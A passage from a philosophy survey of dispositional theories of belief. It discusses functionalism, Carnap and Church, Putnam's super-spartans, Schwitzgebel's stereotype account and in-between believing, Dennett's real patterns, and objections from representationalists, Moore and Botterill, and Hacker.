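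A drawback of the method is that it turns the analysis into a version of *functionalism*, the view that what makes something a belief is its place in a network of causes and effects, including its effects on other inner states. Suppose a second walker responds exactly as the first does in every situation, but has a separate mechanism for each kind of response. One mechanism answers questions about the ice, another moves her feet, and a third makes her call children back. The larger theory requires a single state that helps produce all of these responses, and she has no such state. A functionalist who insists on this requirement has to say that she lacks the belief. For a dispositionalist, the two walkers believe the same thing, just as Rudolfo the alien believes that a field goal is worth three points whatever he has inside him.

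The other problem is that the responses don't determine which state is the belief unless the theory also mentions what causes it. Without its claims about seeing thick ice and being late, the theory has only the claim about stepping. If N₁ and N₂ together make her step out, then ⟨N₁, N₂⟩ and ⟨N₂, N₁⟩ both fit the theory, so nothing determines which state is the belief and which is the desire.

Larger sets of choices don't remove the difficulty. Suppose that crossing dry is worth 1 to the walker, falling through is worth −5, and taking the path is worth 0. If her credence that the ice will hold is 0.9, then the expected value of stepping out is

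0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4

which is better than 0, so she steps out. Now take someone with the opposite tastes, for whom a soaking is worth 1 and a dry crossing is worth −5. Her credence that the ice will hold is only 0.1. For her, the expected value is

0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4

and she steps out too. The trick works for any credence. A person with credence p and ordinary tastes will always make the same choice between ice and path as a person with credence 1 − p and reversed tastes. Their choices can't show which of them believes that the ice will hold.

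The claim that seeing thick ice causes b breaks the tie, much as Stalnaker's condition about where beliefs come from does for his definitions. But then the walker's state is a belief about thick ice partly because of how she came to be in it, and no list of her later responses would include that.

### Believers who do nothing

People also have beliefs that they don't act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three cases: someone who has recently become paralysed, a Muscovite in 1937 who privately thinks Stalin's purges are wrong, and an American who never travels and believes there is at least one church in Nice. If believing something is being disposed to behave in certain ways, all three should have those dispositions. But the paralysed person can't move, the Muscovite keeps quiet, and the American will probably never have a reason to mention churches in Nice.

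The American is the easiest of the three cases to explain. A disposition can exist without ever being triggered, just as salt is soluble even if it never gets wet, and the American would presumably say yes if anyone asked. For the other two, a dispositionalist can add further conditions. The paralysed person would fetch an umbrella if the paralysis healed, and the Muscovite would speak up if the political climate changed.

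Such conditions can lead us to attribute a belief to someone who lacks it. A second Muscovite might approve of the purges in 1937 because he approves of whatever the government does. If the political climate changed, he would quickly come to think that the purges had been wrong, and he would say so too. The same conditional is true of both men, but only the first believes in 1937 that the purges are wrong. As with Martin's electrical wire, the change that is meant to reveal the belief creates it.

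The two men do differ in 1937. The dissenter feels sick when he reads the newspaper and draws bitter conclusions that he keeps to himself. If such feelings and thoughts count as manifestations, as they did for Ryle, the dissenter has plenty of them. An analytical behaviourist can't use this reply, because it mentions feelings and thoughts.

A different reply is that the critics ask for too much precision. Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that many laws of physics hold only *ceteris paribus*, or all else being equal. One of her examples is Snell's law, which relates the angle at which light enters a material to the angle at which it continues through it. The law is false of many crystals, in which the speed of light varies with direction, but physicists still use it. If physicists can accept exceptions, philosophers of mind can presumably say that people who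 believe the ice will hold tend to cross it, all else being equal.

This seems right as far as it goes. A list of dispositions can have exceptions and still be informative, just as "dogs have four legs" is informative although some dogs have three. But we risk explaining away every counterexample by saying that all else wasn't equal. A physicist can avoid this by saying which crystals break Snell's law and why, without already knowing whether the law holds for them. If we try to say what stops a believer from crossing the ice, we soon have to mention a wish to stay dry or a belief that the path is quicker. The account is therefore still circular even with the all-else-equal clause, because it explains belief in terms of desires and other beliefs.

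### Super-spartans

Hilary Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1963) contains the most famous example of a mental state without the usual behaviour, though it concerns pain rather than belief. Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans", who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat. They feel pain as much as anyone and dislike it, and if the subject comes up they say so in a pleasant voice. He then imagines "super-super-spartans", who won't even admit to being in pain. One of them may think that he can't stand another minute but must not scream, because screaming would disgrace his family.

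Putnam concludes that nothing about a person's behaviour follows from the statement that he is in pain, even if we add "normally" or "probably".

The conclusion is too strong if "normally" means "when nothing interferes". The super-super-spartans' determination to keep quiet may interfere with their pain behaviour, just as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking. But to say what is interfering, we have to mention what they want, so an analytical behaviourist can't use this reply either. Putnam's case counts more against behaviourists who want a translation into behavioural language than against dispositionalists in general.

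In one way, belief is easier to hide than pain. Believing that the ice will hold causes no involuntary reaction like a wince. People conceal single beliefs every day without training, so the Muscovite doesn't need superhuman self-control to hide a belief, only caution.

It is much harder to imagine people whose beliefs *never* affect what they do. Putnam's super-spartans keep quiet because they believe that a scream would bring disgrace, so their silence is a response that shows a belief. A walker who wanted to hide all her opinions about ice would have to think about who was watching and what might give her away, and she would act on those thoughts. A community that tried to hide all its beliefs would therefore still show many of them in the effort of concealing the others.

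A better example for belief comes from Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994). Strawson imagines the "weather watchers", creatures rooted to the ground who have thoughts, hopes and beliefs about the weather but are by nature unable to behave in any way. If such creatures are possible, someone can believe that rain is coming without any disposition to behave, even one blocked by self-control or injury. Some behaviourists would no doubt deny that they are possible. A dispositionalist who counts thoughts and feelings as responses can accept them, because a weather watcher who believes that rain is coming is still disposed to be surprised if it stays dry.

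### Counting only a yes

One could keep only the first line of the list. Carnap did this in 1947 by treating belief as a disposition to say yes to a suitably matching sentence. This looks promising because a yes is easy to observe and depends less on the believer's other plans than crossing a pond does. For example, a walker can say yes whether they love or hate cold water.

The American logician Alonzo Church objected in *On Carnap's Analysis of Statements of Assertion and Belief* (1950) that the analysis changes the subject from what someone believes to the words of a particular language. He tested it by translation. Start with "John believes that the ice will hold", and put it into German:

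John glaubt, dass das Eis hält.

A German who knows no English can learn what John believes from a German translation of "John believes that the ice will hold". On Carnap's analysis, that sentence means that John is disposed to say yes to some sentence that matches the English sentence "The ice will hold". A German translation of the analysis must keep those four English words in quotation marks, because the analysis is about them. From this translation, the same reader learns only that John would say yes to something that matches a string of foreign words. The two German sentences therefore differ in meaning, and since a good translation keeps the meaning, the two English sentences must differ too.

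One possible answer is that translators can translate quotations too, as they usually do with the dialogue in a novel. If we put "Das Eis hält" inside the quotation marks, the German reader understands the result, and it is true in the same circumstances as before, since anything that matches one sentence matches the other. This answer is enough if Carnap wants only an analysis that is true of the right people, but it doesn't answer Church if the analysis is supposed to give the meaning of the original sentence, because "John believes that the ice will hold" isn't about English or German.

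Carnap's idea of a match also caused trouble. He counted two sentences as matching if they are built in the same way from parts that are logically equivalent. Church (1954), in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, attacked the resulting view of when two beliefs are the same. Imagine a language with two simple predicates of positive whole numbers. P applies to n if n is less than 3. Q applies to n if there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that

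xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

Fermat's last theorem says that there are no such numbers when n is greater than 2. The theorem is true, so P and Q apply to exactly the same numbers, and for Carnap they are logically equivalent. The sentences "some number is Q but not P" and "some number is P but not P" are built in the same way from equivalent parts, so they match. But someone who thought Fermat was wrong would believe the first, and hardly anyone would believe the second.

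Church preferred to treat belief as a relation between a person and a proposition rather than a sentence. Feldman (1975), in *Non-propositional analyses of belief*, points out some advantages of this view, including that Nixon and Brezhnev can both believe that detente is good although they would use different sentences to say so, and that someone can believe a thing that nobody has ever put or will ever put into words. But the view requires us to accept that propositions exist, which some philosophers, including the later G. E. Moore, refused to do. Even if propositions exist, we still need to know what makes it true that John believes one.

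A more familiar problem is insincerity, as when the walker says yes to calm a child. Counting only sincere answers doesn't solve it, because a sincere yes is one from a person who believes what she is agreeing to. The definition of belief is therefore still circular when the list is restricted to speech.

Some believers can't say what they believe. Carnap's phrase "in some language" covers speakers of any language, but not Marcus's thirsty dog in the desert. A two-year-old who has watched her mother hide a biscuit in a tin will go to the tin for it before she can understand the question "Is there a biscuit in the tin?". If the dog and the child have beliefs, no account that counts only assent can be complete.

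### Carnap's change of mind

Carnap accepted that a "yes" answer can't settle what someone believes. In *On Belief Sentences* (1954), a reply to Church, he proposed that psychologists treat belief as a theoretical concept, as physicists treat temperature or electric charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) explains that, on one understanding, a term is theoretical if the axioms of a scientific theory determine its meaning, as Newton's laws do for "force". Carnap now held that we can't translate a sentence about belief into sentences about observable behaviour, or deduce it from them. At best, we can infer from what John says that he probably believes the ice will hold.

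The change was less sudden than it looks. Ambrus quotes a 1938 passage in which Carnap already denies that anger is the same as an angry creature's movements, which he calls symptoms. Carnap also claimed that he had thought of belief as theoretical when he wrote the 1947 analysis, but had simplified the analysis because he hadn't yet seen that belief's being theoretical affected it.

An argument by Chisholm had made the simple version very hard to defend. Suppose Karl, who speaks German, believes that the animal in front of him is a dog. He is disposed to say yes to "Hund", but that shows what he believes only if "Hund" means *dog* to him, and "means" is not a behavioural term. Carnap tried to explain meaning in terms of behaviour. On his account, roughly, the meaning of "Hund" for Karl is the condition something must meet for him to say yes when we point to it and ask "Hund?".

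Chisholm replied that Karl will also say yes to a fox if he mistakes it for a dog, so by Carnap's test "Hund" would apply to that fox. We could instead require that Karl *believe* the animal meets the condition, but then the explanation of belief would itself rely on belief. According to Ambrus, Carnap conceded in 1955 that we can identify a person's beliefs only by taking their other inner states into account.

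Carnap set out the general view in *The Methodological Character of Theoretical Concepts* (1956), where he contrasts theoretical terms with *pure disposition terms*. We must be able to introduce a pure disposition term step by step from words for observable properties, its whole meaning must be the connection between a stimulus and a response, and that connection must hold without exception. So if the stimulus occurs without the response, the thing doesn't have the disposition. No test of a theoretical term is that conclusive, because a scientist who doesn't get the expected result can always ask whether something disturbed the test.

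Suppose the neighbour asks the walker whether the ice will hold and she says no, with a straight face, to tease him. If "believes that the ice will hold" were a pure disposition term whose response is saying yes, her answer would prove that she doesn't believe it. Carnap's reduction sentence from the 1930s has that consequence. If the term is theoretical, her answer is only evidence against the belief, and we can discount it when we see her wink and walk out onto the pond.

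By Carnap's standard, hardly any ordinary disposition word is a pure disposition term. "Fragile", for example, is not one, because he requires the connection to hold without exception, and cases like the packed glass are exceptions. Someone who agrees with Carnap that belief is theoretical can therefore still call it a disposition in the sense that fragility is one.

Carnap's "probably" refers to how likely it is that someone who responds is a believer, whereas Skinner was interested in how likely a believer is to respond. These probabilities can differ widely. Suppose a frightened child asks a hundred adults whether the ice will hold, and fifty of them believe that it will. Forty-five of the believers say yes, but so do forty of the others, to be kind. The probability that a believer says yes is 45/50, or 0.9, but the probability that someone who says yes is a believer is only 45/85, or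 about 0.53.

Many others shared Carnap's view by this time. His paper appeared in *The Foundations of Science and the Concepts of Psychology and Psychoanalysis*, where Feigl and Scriven (1956) report that the staff of their research centre in Minnesota agreed almost unanimously that theoretical concepts get their meaning from their place in a net of laws. The same volume includes a paper by Skinner, who dismisses Freud's concepts as superfluous, and a long reply in which Michael Scriven argues that Skinner's own approach breaks the rules he sets for others.

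Carnap's view relies on a psychological theory that nobody has written, which is its weak point. If the laws of psychology determine what "belief" means, we need to know which laws those are. Ambrus notes that Carnap's later papers on theoretical terms deal only with physics, so Carnap never specified the laws. Lewis's platitudes are one attempt to supply them, but it is debatable whether the platitudes are scientific laws.

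### A rule in place of a list

Rowland Stout defends philosophical behaviourism in *The Inner Life of a Rational Agent* (2006). He accepts that we can't list the behaviour that belongs to a belief one situation at a time, but he thinks we can describe it as behaviour that is sensitive to practical reasons. Given a goal and some assumptions about the world, there are things a person should do to reach the goal. On Stout's approach, the walker believes that the ice will hold if she is disposed to do what she should do on the assumption that it will.

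This replaces the list with a rule. We can't write down every move a good chess player would make to protect her queen, because there are too many positions, but we still know what to expect if we know that she protects her queen. In the same way, the rule covers what the walker should do in situations nobody has thought of yet, such as her hat blowing onto the pond.

Stout can also use the rule to answer the circularity objection. Geach's Johnson stands in the market-place because that is what someone should do if he has a penance to perform and rain is on its way. Stout can describe Johnson's behaviour as following what would be reasonable given that goal and that assumption, without saying that Johnson *wants* to perform a penance or *believes* that rain is coming.

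Some of the old problems remain for Stout's account. "Should" and "reasonable" don't describe bodily movements, so Skinner would hardly have recognised the account as behaviourism. An assumption and a goal can still call for the same behaviour as their opposites. Strawson's weather watchers would also have no beliefs, though some readers may accept that.

I think the objections refute one version of the dispositional account, on which a belief is equivalent to a finite list of behaviours described without mental terms.

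They do not rule out several other views. A functionalist can define the mental terms together, Stout can offer a rule, and a dispositionalist who does not seek a reduction can leave the list open-ended and include thoughts, feelings and other beliefs in it.

All three work best for people whose responses are consistent. Suppose the walker says yes whenever anyone asks whether the ice will hold, and lets her daughter skate on the pond, but takes the path every morning instead of crossing the ice, even when she is late and although she doesn't mind cold water. No single assumption about the ice explains everything she does.

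## Can a looser pattern replace the list?

If a walker's words and actions conflict in this way, most people would hesitate to say whether she believes that the ice will hold. She seems to believe it in some respects and not in others. A fixed list of required responses rules out that answer, but looser accounts allow it. Perhaps someone counts as a believer if she is enough like a typical one, or if treating her as a believer is a good way to predict her behavior. Another strategy is to keep only one response on the list, such as judging that the ice will hold, and treat the others as consequences of it.

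### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) starts from stereotypes, the clusters of properties that people tend to associate with a thing. Stripes and four legs are part of the stereotype of a tiger, though a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. A *dispositional stereotype* is a cluster of dispositions. The one for being hot-tempered includes getting angry over small things and cooling off slowly after a fight. Being hot-tempered is just matching that stereotype, and Schwitzgebel thinks belief works in much the same way.

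His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some of the dispositions in its stereotype are behavioural, such as offering beer to a thirsty guest. Others are *phenomenal*, meaning dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise on opening the fridge and finding no beer. A third kind, which he calls *cognitive*, includes dispositions to draw conclusions, for instance that there is something in the fridge.

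Nobody could write out the whole stereotype for a belief, but Schwitzgebel's account requires only that people can tell which dispositions go with a belief when the question comes up. They can do this even for beliefs that nobody has considered, such as the belief that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard.

A person with all the dispositions in the stereotype has the belief, and a person with none of them doesn't. For everyone else, ascribing the belief is more appropriate when they have more of the dispositions and when the ones they have are more central. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and how much each one matters depends on why we are asking whether the person has the belief.

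Schwitzgebel gives no formula, but a crude one shows how the context can change the answer. Let dᵢ be 1 if a person has disposition i and 0 if not, and let wᵢ be the weight we give to that disposition. Then the degree of match is

M = (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Suppose the walker says yes when asked, lets her daughter skate, and would be startled if the ice cracked, but doesn't cross when she is late. If we count only these four dispositions and weight them equally, M is 3/4. A colleague waiting for her at the far side of the pond cares mostly about whether she will cross, so he might give crossing a weight of 7 and the others a weight of 1 each. For him M is 3/10, although the walker hasn't changed.

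Schwitzgebel wants to say when we can ascribe a particular belief to a particular person, not to reduce all talk of belief to other terms. The stereotype can therefore mention other beliefs and desires, and the charge of circularity doesn't count against him.

### Excuses

Some mismatches don't count against a belief. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Joe knows about the beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer any to a guest. He would also keep quiet if speaking would set off a bomb, or if he had blacked out. In each case he has an excuse. But if he understands the guest's question and sincerely answers that there is no beer, it is natural to conclude that he doesn't realise it is there. The case is less clear if Joe has filled the fridge with Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a kind of beer.

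Excused mismatches tend not to spread to the person's other behaviour. Once the danger has passed, Joe behaves like any other believer, whereas a sincere denial suggests that he will also fail to look in the fridge when he wants a beer. Schwitzgebel considers making this the official test for excusing a mismatch, but decides that it would add little, since it amounts to saying that we can ignore an exception when the generalisation mostly still holds. He leaves it to practised judgement to decide which mismatches to excuse, as he thinks scientists do with exceptions to their own all-else-equal laws.

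This is less evasive than it sounds. If a friend holds the walker's sleeve one morning, that excuses her for staying off the ice that morning. But if she avoids the ice all winter, with no friend holding her back and no dislike of cold water, neither excuse applies, and it is fair to count the mismatch against her having the belief.

### Juliet

When the mismatches are neither excused nor overwhelming, Schwitzgebel says that the person is *in between* believing and not believing. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when the anarchist is a man. We can say that she believes the rule if we want to predict which side she would take in a debate about Spanish grammar, but we shouldn't if we want to predict whether she will make mistakes when speaking Spanish.

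Schwitzgebel's best-known case, from *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), is Juliet, a philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and sincerely holds that all races are equally intelligent. She defends this view well and often. But on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. An excellent essay surprises her more if its author is black, and her bias affects her grading. It takes more evidence to convince her that a job applicant is clever if the applicant is black. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it, without much success.

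It is tempting to think that Juliet must really believe one thing or the other. Schwitzgebel considers several philosophers who give firmer answers than his own:

- Aaron Zimmerman says that she believes in equality, since she isn't ignorant of it and further argument wouldn't help her. Schwitzgebel replies that two black students she has treated unfairly could say, without any obvious mistake, that she doesn't really believe it.
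- Tamar Gendler agrees that Juliet believes in equality, but adds that she has a contrary *alief*, a habitual and automatic tendency to respond. Beliefs change with evidence, Gendler argues, and aliefs change with habit. Schwitzgebel doubts that the two come apart so neatly. Someone who learns that "LOL" doesn't mean "lots of love" soon reacts to it differently, and Juliet's egalitarian judgement probably owes something to her politics as well as to the evidence.
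- David Hunter says that she has the racist belief, because that is how she acts and reacts. But she also argues and reasons as an egalitarian, and Schwitzgebel sees no reason to leave this out.
- Brie Gertler suggests that she believes both. Schwitzgebel thinks this is confusing until someone explains in which respects she is an egalitarian and in which she isn't, and that the explanation makes the claim about two beliefs unnecessary.
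- Darrell Rowbottom says that Juliet switches between the two beliefs. It is then unclear what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither.

Juliet's condition differs from low confidence, because she may be willing to bet at long odds that the races are equally intelligent. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in this would feel unsure whenever the question arose.

Schwitzgebel concludes that judging something to be true, even with complete conviction, isn't enough for believing it, because a judgement is a momentary event and a belief is how a person is disposed to live. He admits that his case for using "belief" this way is partly practical. If we count sincere judgement as belief, we can too easily assure ourselves that we believe in equality, or believe our students deserve respect, without looking at how we behave.

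That is a good reason to pay attention to our behaviour, but a weaker reason to think that Juliet lacks a belief, since Gendler could give her the same advice by telling her to watch her aliefs.

### One response and its effects

When a fragile glass breaks, the wine may stain the carpet. Breaking is the manifestation of the glass's fragility, while the stain is only an effect of the breaking and depends on whether there was wine in the glass. It would be a mistake to define fragility by listing stains, and some philosophers think dispositionalists have made a similar mistake about belief. These philosophers say that believing the ice will hold has only one manifestation, which is judging or feeling that it will. The walker's crossing of the pond, like the stain, is a further effect, and it depends on her wish to be on time as well as her judgement.

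A view of this kind doesn't need a list of behaviours. If the walker stays off the ice because she is enjoying the long way round, her belief has manifested in the usual way, and only its effects differ. The view also allows Strawson's weather watchers to have beliefs, since they can judge that rain is coming.

L. J. Cohen defended a version based on feeling in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). He held that to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when considering the matter, whether or not one is willing to act or speak accordingly. Declan Smithies similarly ties belief to a feeling of conviction. On either view, Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent if she reliably feels convinced of it when she thinks about it, and her surprise at a good essay must have another explanation.

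Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, objects that a feeling that something is true is usually a hunch, which we have when we lack good grounds. People can feel very strongly that Jack and Jill will be happy together, but once they have read the wedding announcement in the newspaper, it would be odd for them to feel very strongly that the couple are married, rather than simply believe it. Hacker also argues that we can ask someone for her reasons for believing something, whereas a hunch doesn't rest on reasons.

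Cohen could reply that he means the sense of conviction that comes with the announcement, rather than a hunch. But Hacker thinks we can explain feeling convinced only by mentioning belief, which would make the account circular. Someone who chooses judgement as the manifestation has the same problem if judging is just having a belief come to mind. A defender therefore needs to say what a judgement is without mentioning belief, perhaps by describing its role in reasoning.

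Some in-between cases remain even if the list is reduced to judgement. Geraldine, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana when her husband raises the subject, but in a different mood she would tell her therapist that he does. Her judgements conflict, so they don't settle what she believes while she is busy at work.

The thirsty dog is also a problem. On this view, the dog believes there is water ahead only if it can judge that there is. We would presumably learn whether it can from the way it runs, which is the kind of evidence the view was supposed to make secondary.

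### Patterns with noise

Dennett's alternative is *interpretationism*, the view that a system has whatever beliefs we would attribute to it under the best interpretation of its behaviour. To interpret a system, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. If this method predicts the system's behaviour well enough, the system has those beliefs.

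In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of every particle on Earth but have no idea that people have beliefs. They watch a woman answer the phone and say that her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. A human observer immediately predicts that a car will arrive with two people in it. The Martians need an enormous calculation to make the same prediction, and they would find the human's success miraculous. Dennett thinks they have missed a pattern that really exists.

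How accurate must the pattern be? *Real Patterns* (1991) contains six pictures that Dennett made with the same program. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the rows together form five black blocks. The program then added random noise at different levels. At 1 per cent noise the blocks are obvious, and at 50 per cent nobody can see them.

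Dennett says that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every dot. Copying a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can instead say "five black blocks" and record the exceptions. If each dot has an independent probability q of coming out wrong, then recording the exceptions takes, on average, at least

900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)]

bits. For Dennett's noise levels, this gives:

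| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots, on average | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 |

In frame F, listing the exceptions takes as many bits as describing the whole picture, so mentioning the blocks saves nothing. The pattern in frame E is very noisy, but using it still saves some bits.

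In the walker's case, the wrong dots are occasions when she doesn't do what a believer would do. They can fall anywhere, so there is no particular response she has to give. She may also fit two patterns at once. One neighbour says she believes the ice will hold but has a strange attachment to the path. Another says she doubts it will hold and is putting on a brave face for her daughter. Each neighbour treats some of her behaviour as noise. Dennett thinks two such interpretations can do equally well overall, and then there may be no further fact about which is right.

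Dennett's account differs from Schwitzgebel's mainly in the role of experience. Schwitzgebel treats the walker's private alarm at a creak as part of her belief, whereas for Dennett it matters only insofar as it contributes to a pattern in what she does.

### Does a disposition explain anything?

Representationalists complain that all these accounts describe the outward signs of belief and leave out what produces them. Just as fragility can't break a glass unless something hits it, they argue, a disposition to cross the ice can't make the walker cross unless some event in her mind triggers it. The obvious candidate for that event is the activation of a mental representation. But if representations do all the causing, it seems perverse to say that the belief is something else.

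A dispositionalist can give the same answer she gave about the alien Rudolfo. Representations may cause behavior in human beings, but they are only the mechanism behind the dispositions that make up the belief. The drawback is that anyone who wants to know how the walker's belief moved her legs has to ask a psychologist about the mechanism.

A stronger objection is that belief seems to have laws of its own. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs. They then paid 20 of the students $1 each, and another 20 $20 each, to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. When the students later rated how enjoyable the tasks were on a scale from −5 to +5, the average was 1.35 in the $1 group, −0.05 in the $20 group, and −0.45 among 20 students who hadn't lied to anyone. Festinger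 proposed that people feel *dissonance*, an unpleasant tension, when their beliefs conflict. In his view, the students paid $1 lacked the good excuse for lying that $20 provided, so they could relieve the tension only by coming to believe that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

Representationalists take such findings to show that beliefs are inner states with definite causes and effects, which psychologists discover by experiment. A stereotype made up of common knowledge about believers doesn't predict that a smaller payment will change more minds.

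That is true, but Schwitzgebel's account is about what it is to believe that the tasks were fun, not how people come to believe it. Festinger and Carlsmith also measured belief by a response, a mark on a scale. Daryl Bem even argued in 1967 that dissonance isn't needed to explain the result, because the students may have inferred their opinion from seeing themselves praise the tasks for a dollar.

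Another finding, the *sleeper effect*, is that a message people reject at first can become more persuasive over the following weeks. Critics find it hard to see how a disposition could strengthen when nothing has exercised it, but dispositions often do. For example, a rubber band becomes more brittle as it sits in a drawer.

Card sorting is harder for the dispositionalist to explain. People are quicker to pick out the spades and clubs from a pack than to pick out the cards that are neither hearts nor diamonds, although both instructions call for the same pile. A representationalist can say that the slower sorters use a representation containing "not" and have to translate it for each card. A dispositionalist can say that the slower sorters have a different disposition, but that only restates the result. To explain the difference, she has to appeal to representations too. So dispositionalism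 isn't a substitute for cognitive psychology, but it doesn't follow that believing something is the same as storing a representation of it.

### Storage and access

Schwitzgebel originally presented in-between cases as a difficulty for representationalism. If believing something means having a sentence in a "belief box", then presumably the sentence is either in the box or not.

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply that a representation can be stored without being accessible to every process that might use it. They use this distinction to separate cases that Schwitzgebel groups together. A man who can no longer recall his old friend Konstantin's name, but picks it out of a list, still has the name stored but has partly lost access to it. Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but won't defend the idea in a debate, has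 two conflicting beliefs. Juliet has an egalitarian belief and some lower-level state that affects her reactions without being available to consciousness.

They cite *blindsight* as evidence that information can guide some responses but not others. Patients with damage to the brain's main visual area say they can't see objects in part of their visual field, yet some can steer round those objects.

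This seems more informative than saying that Antonio and the forgetful friend each match a stereotype to some extent. But Moore and Botterill don't claim that every case has a yes-or-no answer. A representation might affect one minor system once in a lifetime, and they see no need for a rule about when that counts as really believing. Schwitzgebel accepts that representationalists can be gradualists, because a stored representation may play only part of a belief's usual role. In-between cases therefore give neither side much advantage.

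### Do most beliefs have a stereotype?

Moore and Botterill have a more serious objection, based on the familiar point that what a believer does depends on her other mental states. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock wouldn't drink from it, but Socrates did. Schwitzgebel treats this as an exception that needs an excuse. Moore and Botterill think this is a mistake, because most beliefs have no normal response for an exception to depart from.

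They sort beliefs by their connection with desires. Beliefs in the first group have a customary connection, as when people who expect rain take umbrellas. Philosophers nearly always choose examples of this sort, and these beliefs have something like a stereotype. In the second group, the response varies with the person and the situation. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may leap out of bed to catch a train or go back under the duvet, and a soldier on a battlefield will do something else. Beliefs in the third group have hardly any connection with everyday desires. The beliefs that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Hannibal crossed the Alps show mainly in what people say, and people say such things only when they want to be informative.

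Moore and Botterill compare the stereotype account to trying to define the distance between two places by the travel time between them, which depends on whether one drives or limps. They conclude that a belief is stored information, which by itself doesn't incline anyone to do anything, unlike a trait such as greed, which shows itself in a characteristic way.

The objection is strong against stereotypes made up of behaviour, but weaker against Schwitzgebel's, which also include conclusions and feelings. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena is disposed to conclude that he didn't die in Paris, and to be puzzled by a plaque in Paris that marks a room as the place where he died. Neither response requires any particular desire, though both require some other beliefs, such as that St Helena isn't in Paris.

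But we have to work out that puzzlement at the plaque belongs to the stereotype, because hardly anyone has met a person in that situation. We do this by asking what would make sense for someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena. So we derive the stereotype from the belief's content and some assumptions about how people reason, much as Stout's rule derives behaviour from an assumption and a goal. Schwitzgebel can accept this, since he never claimed to explain content, but his account doesn't explain what makes a state *about* St Helena.

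### Hacker's denial

Hacker objects to more than Cohen's view. He gives ten reasons for denying that believing is any sort of disposition. Several of them rely on the ordinary sense of a person's disposition, a lasting trait such as being irritable or cheerful. Saying that someone believes it will rain doesn't describe her character. And no one has a cheerful disposition for only a few moments, or without ever being cheerful, whereas people can believe a piece of gossip for a few moments and have many beliefs that they never express.

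Most dispositionalists would agree with all of that and say that they use "disposition" more broadly, as when we say that salt has a disposition to dissolve. Hacker anticipates this reply and asks what "as if" means in the claim that believing is a tendency to act *as if* the ice will hold. In Stalin's Russia, sensible people acted as if Stalin were benevolent because they knew that he wasn't. Foxes act as if protein were nutritious but have no beliefs about protein. To rule out such cases, he thinks, we have to say that the person acts as if she *believed* the proposition, which makes the definition circular. This objection counts against Braithwaite and Marcus more than against Schwitzgebel, since the frightened Russian has few of the thoughts and feelings of someone who admires Stalin.

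Other arguments don't depend on the word "disposition". If the walker believes that the ice will hold, she is either right or wrong, but an irritable person isn't right or wrong in being irritable. It is also a kind of contradiction to say "I believe that the ice will hold, but it won't", but not to say "I tend to behave as if the ice will hold, but it won't".

A dispositionalist can answer the point about being right or wrong by saying that the walker's tendencies fit some states of the world and not others. If the ice is thin, the conclusions she is disposed to draw will be false, so it makes sense to call her wrong, even though nothing similar is true of irritability.

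The contradiction is more puzzling, but Hacker himself gives part of an answer. He points out that people often use "I believe" to qualify or endorse a claim rather than to report on themselves. Someone who says "I believe that the ice will hold, but it won't" therefore endorses the claim and then takes it back. A dispositional account is about what makes it true that she believes the ice will hold, and there is nothing odd about saying of her, "She believes that the ice will hold, but it won't."

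Hacker's best argument is about explanation. If we say that the walker crosses because she believes that the ice will hold, we give her reason for crossing. If we say that a man shouts because he is irritable, we describe what he is like, not his reason for shouting. Hacker adds that someone is liable to act as though the ice will hold *because* she believes it will, so her belief can't consist in that liability. A dispositionalist can reply that the walker's reason is that the ice will hold, which is what she believes, and that her disposition consists partly in treating this as a reason. For this reply to succeed, anyone who hopes to reduce belief to dispositions must explain treating something as a reason without mentioning belief, though Schwitzgebel doesn't have to.

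### What people say about mixed cases

A stereotype consists of what people associate with a belief, so one way to investigate it is to ask them. Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel did so in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2013). In one of their stories, Kate has studied hard for a history exam and learnt the year of Queen Elizabeth's death. With a minute left, she panics, thinks she can't remember, decides to guess and writes "1603", which is correct. Of the respondents asked whether Kate *knew* the date, 87 per cent said yes, compared with only 37 per cent of those asked whether she *believed* that Elizabeth died in 1603.

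The result surprised many philosophers, who usually assume that knowing something requires believing it. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (2013) that respondents may have taken the question to be about what was in Kate's mind as she wrote. When Rose and Schaffer made clear that they meant a belief she might still have without being able to bring it to mind, most respondents said she had it.

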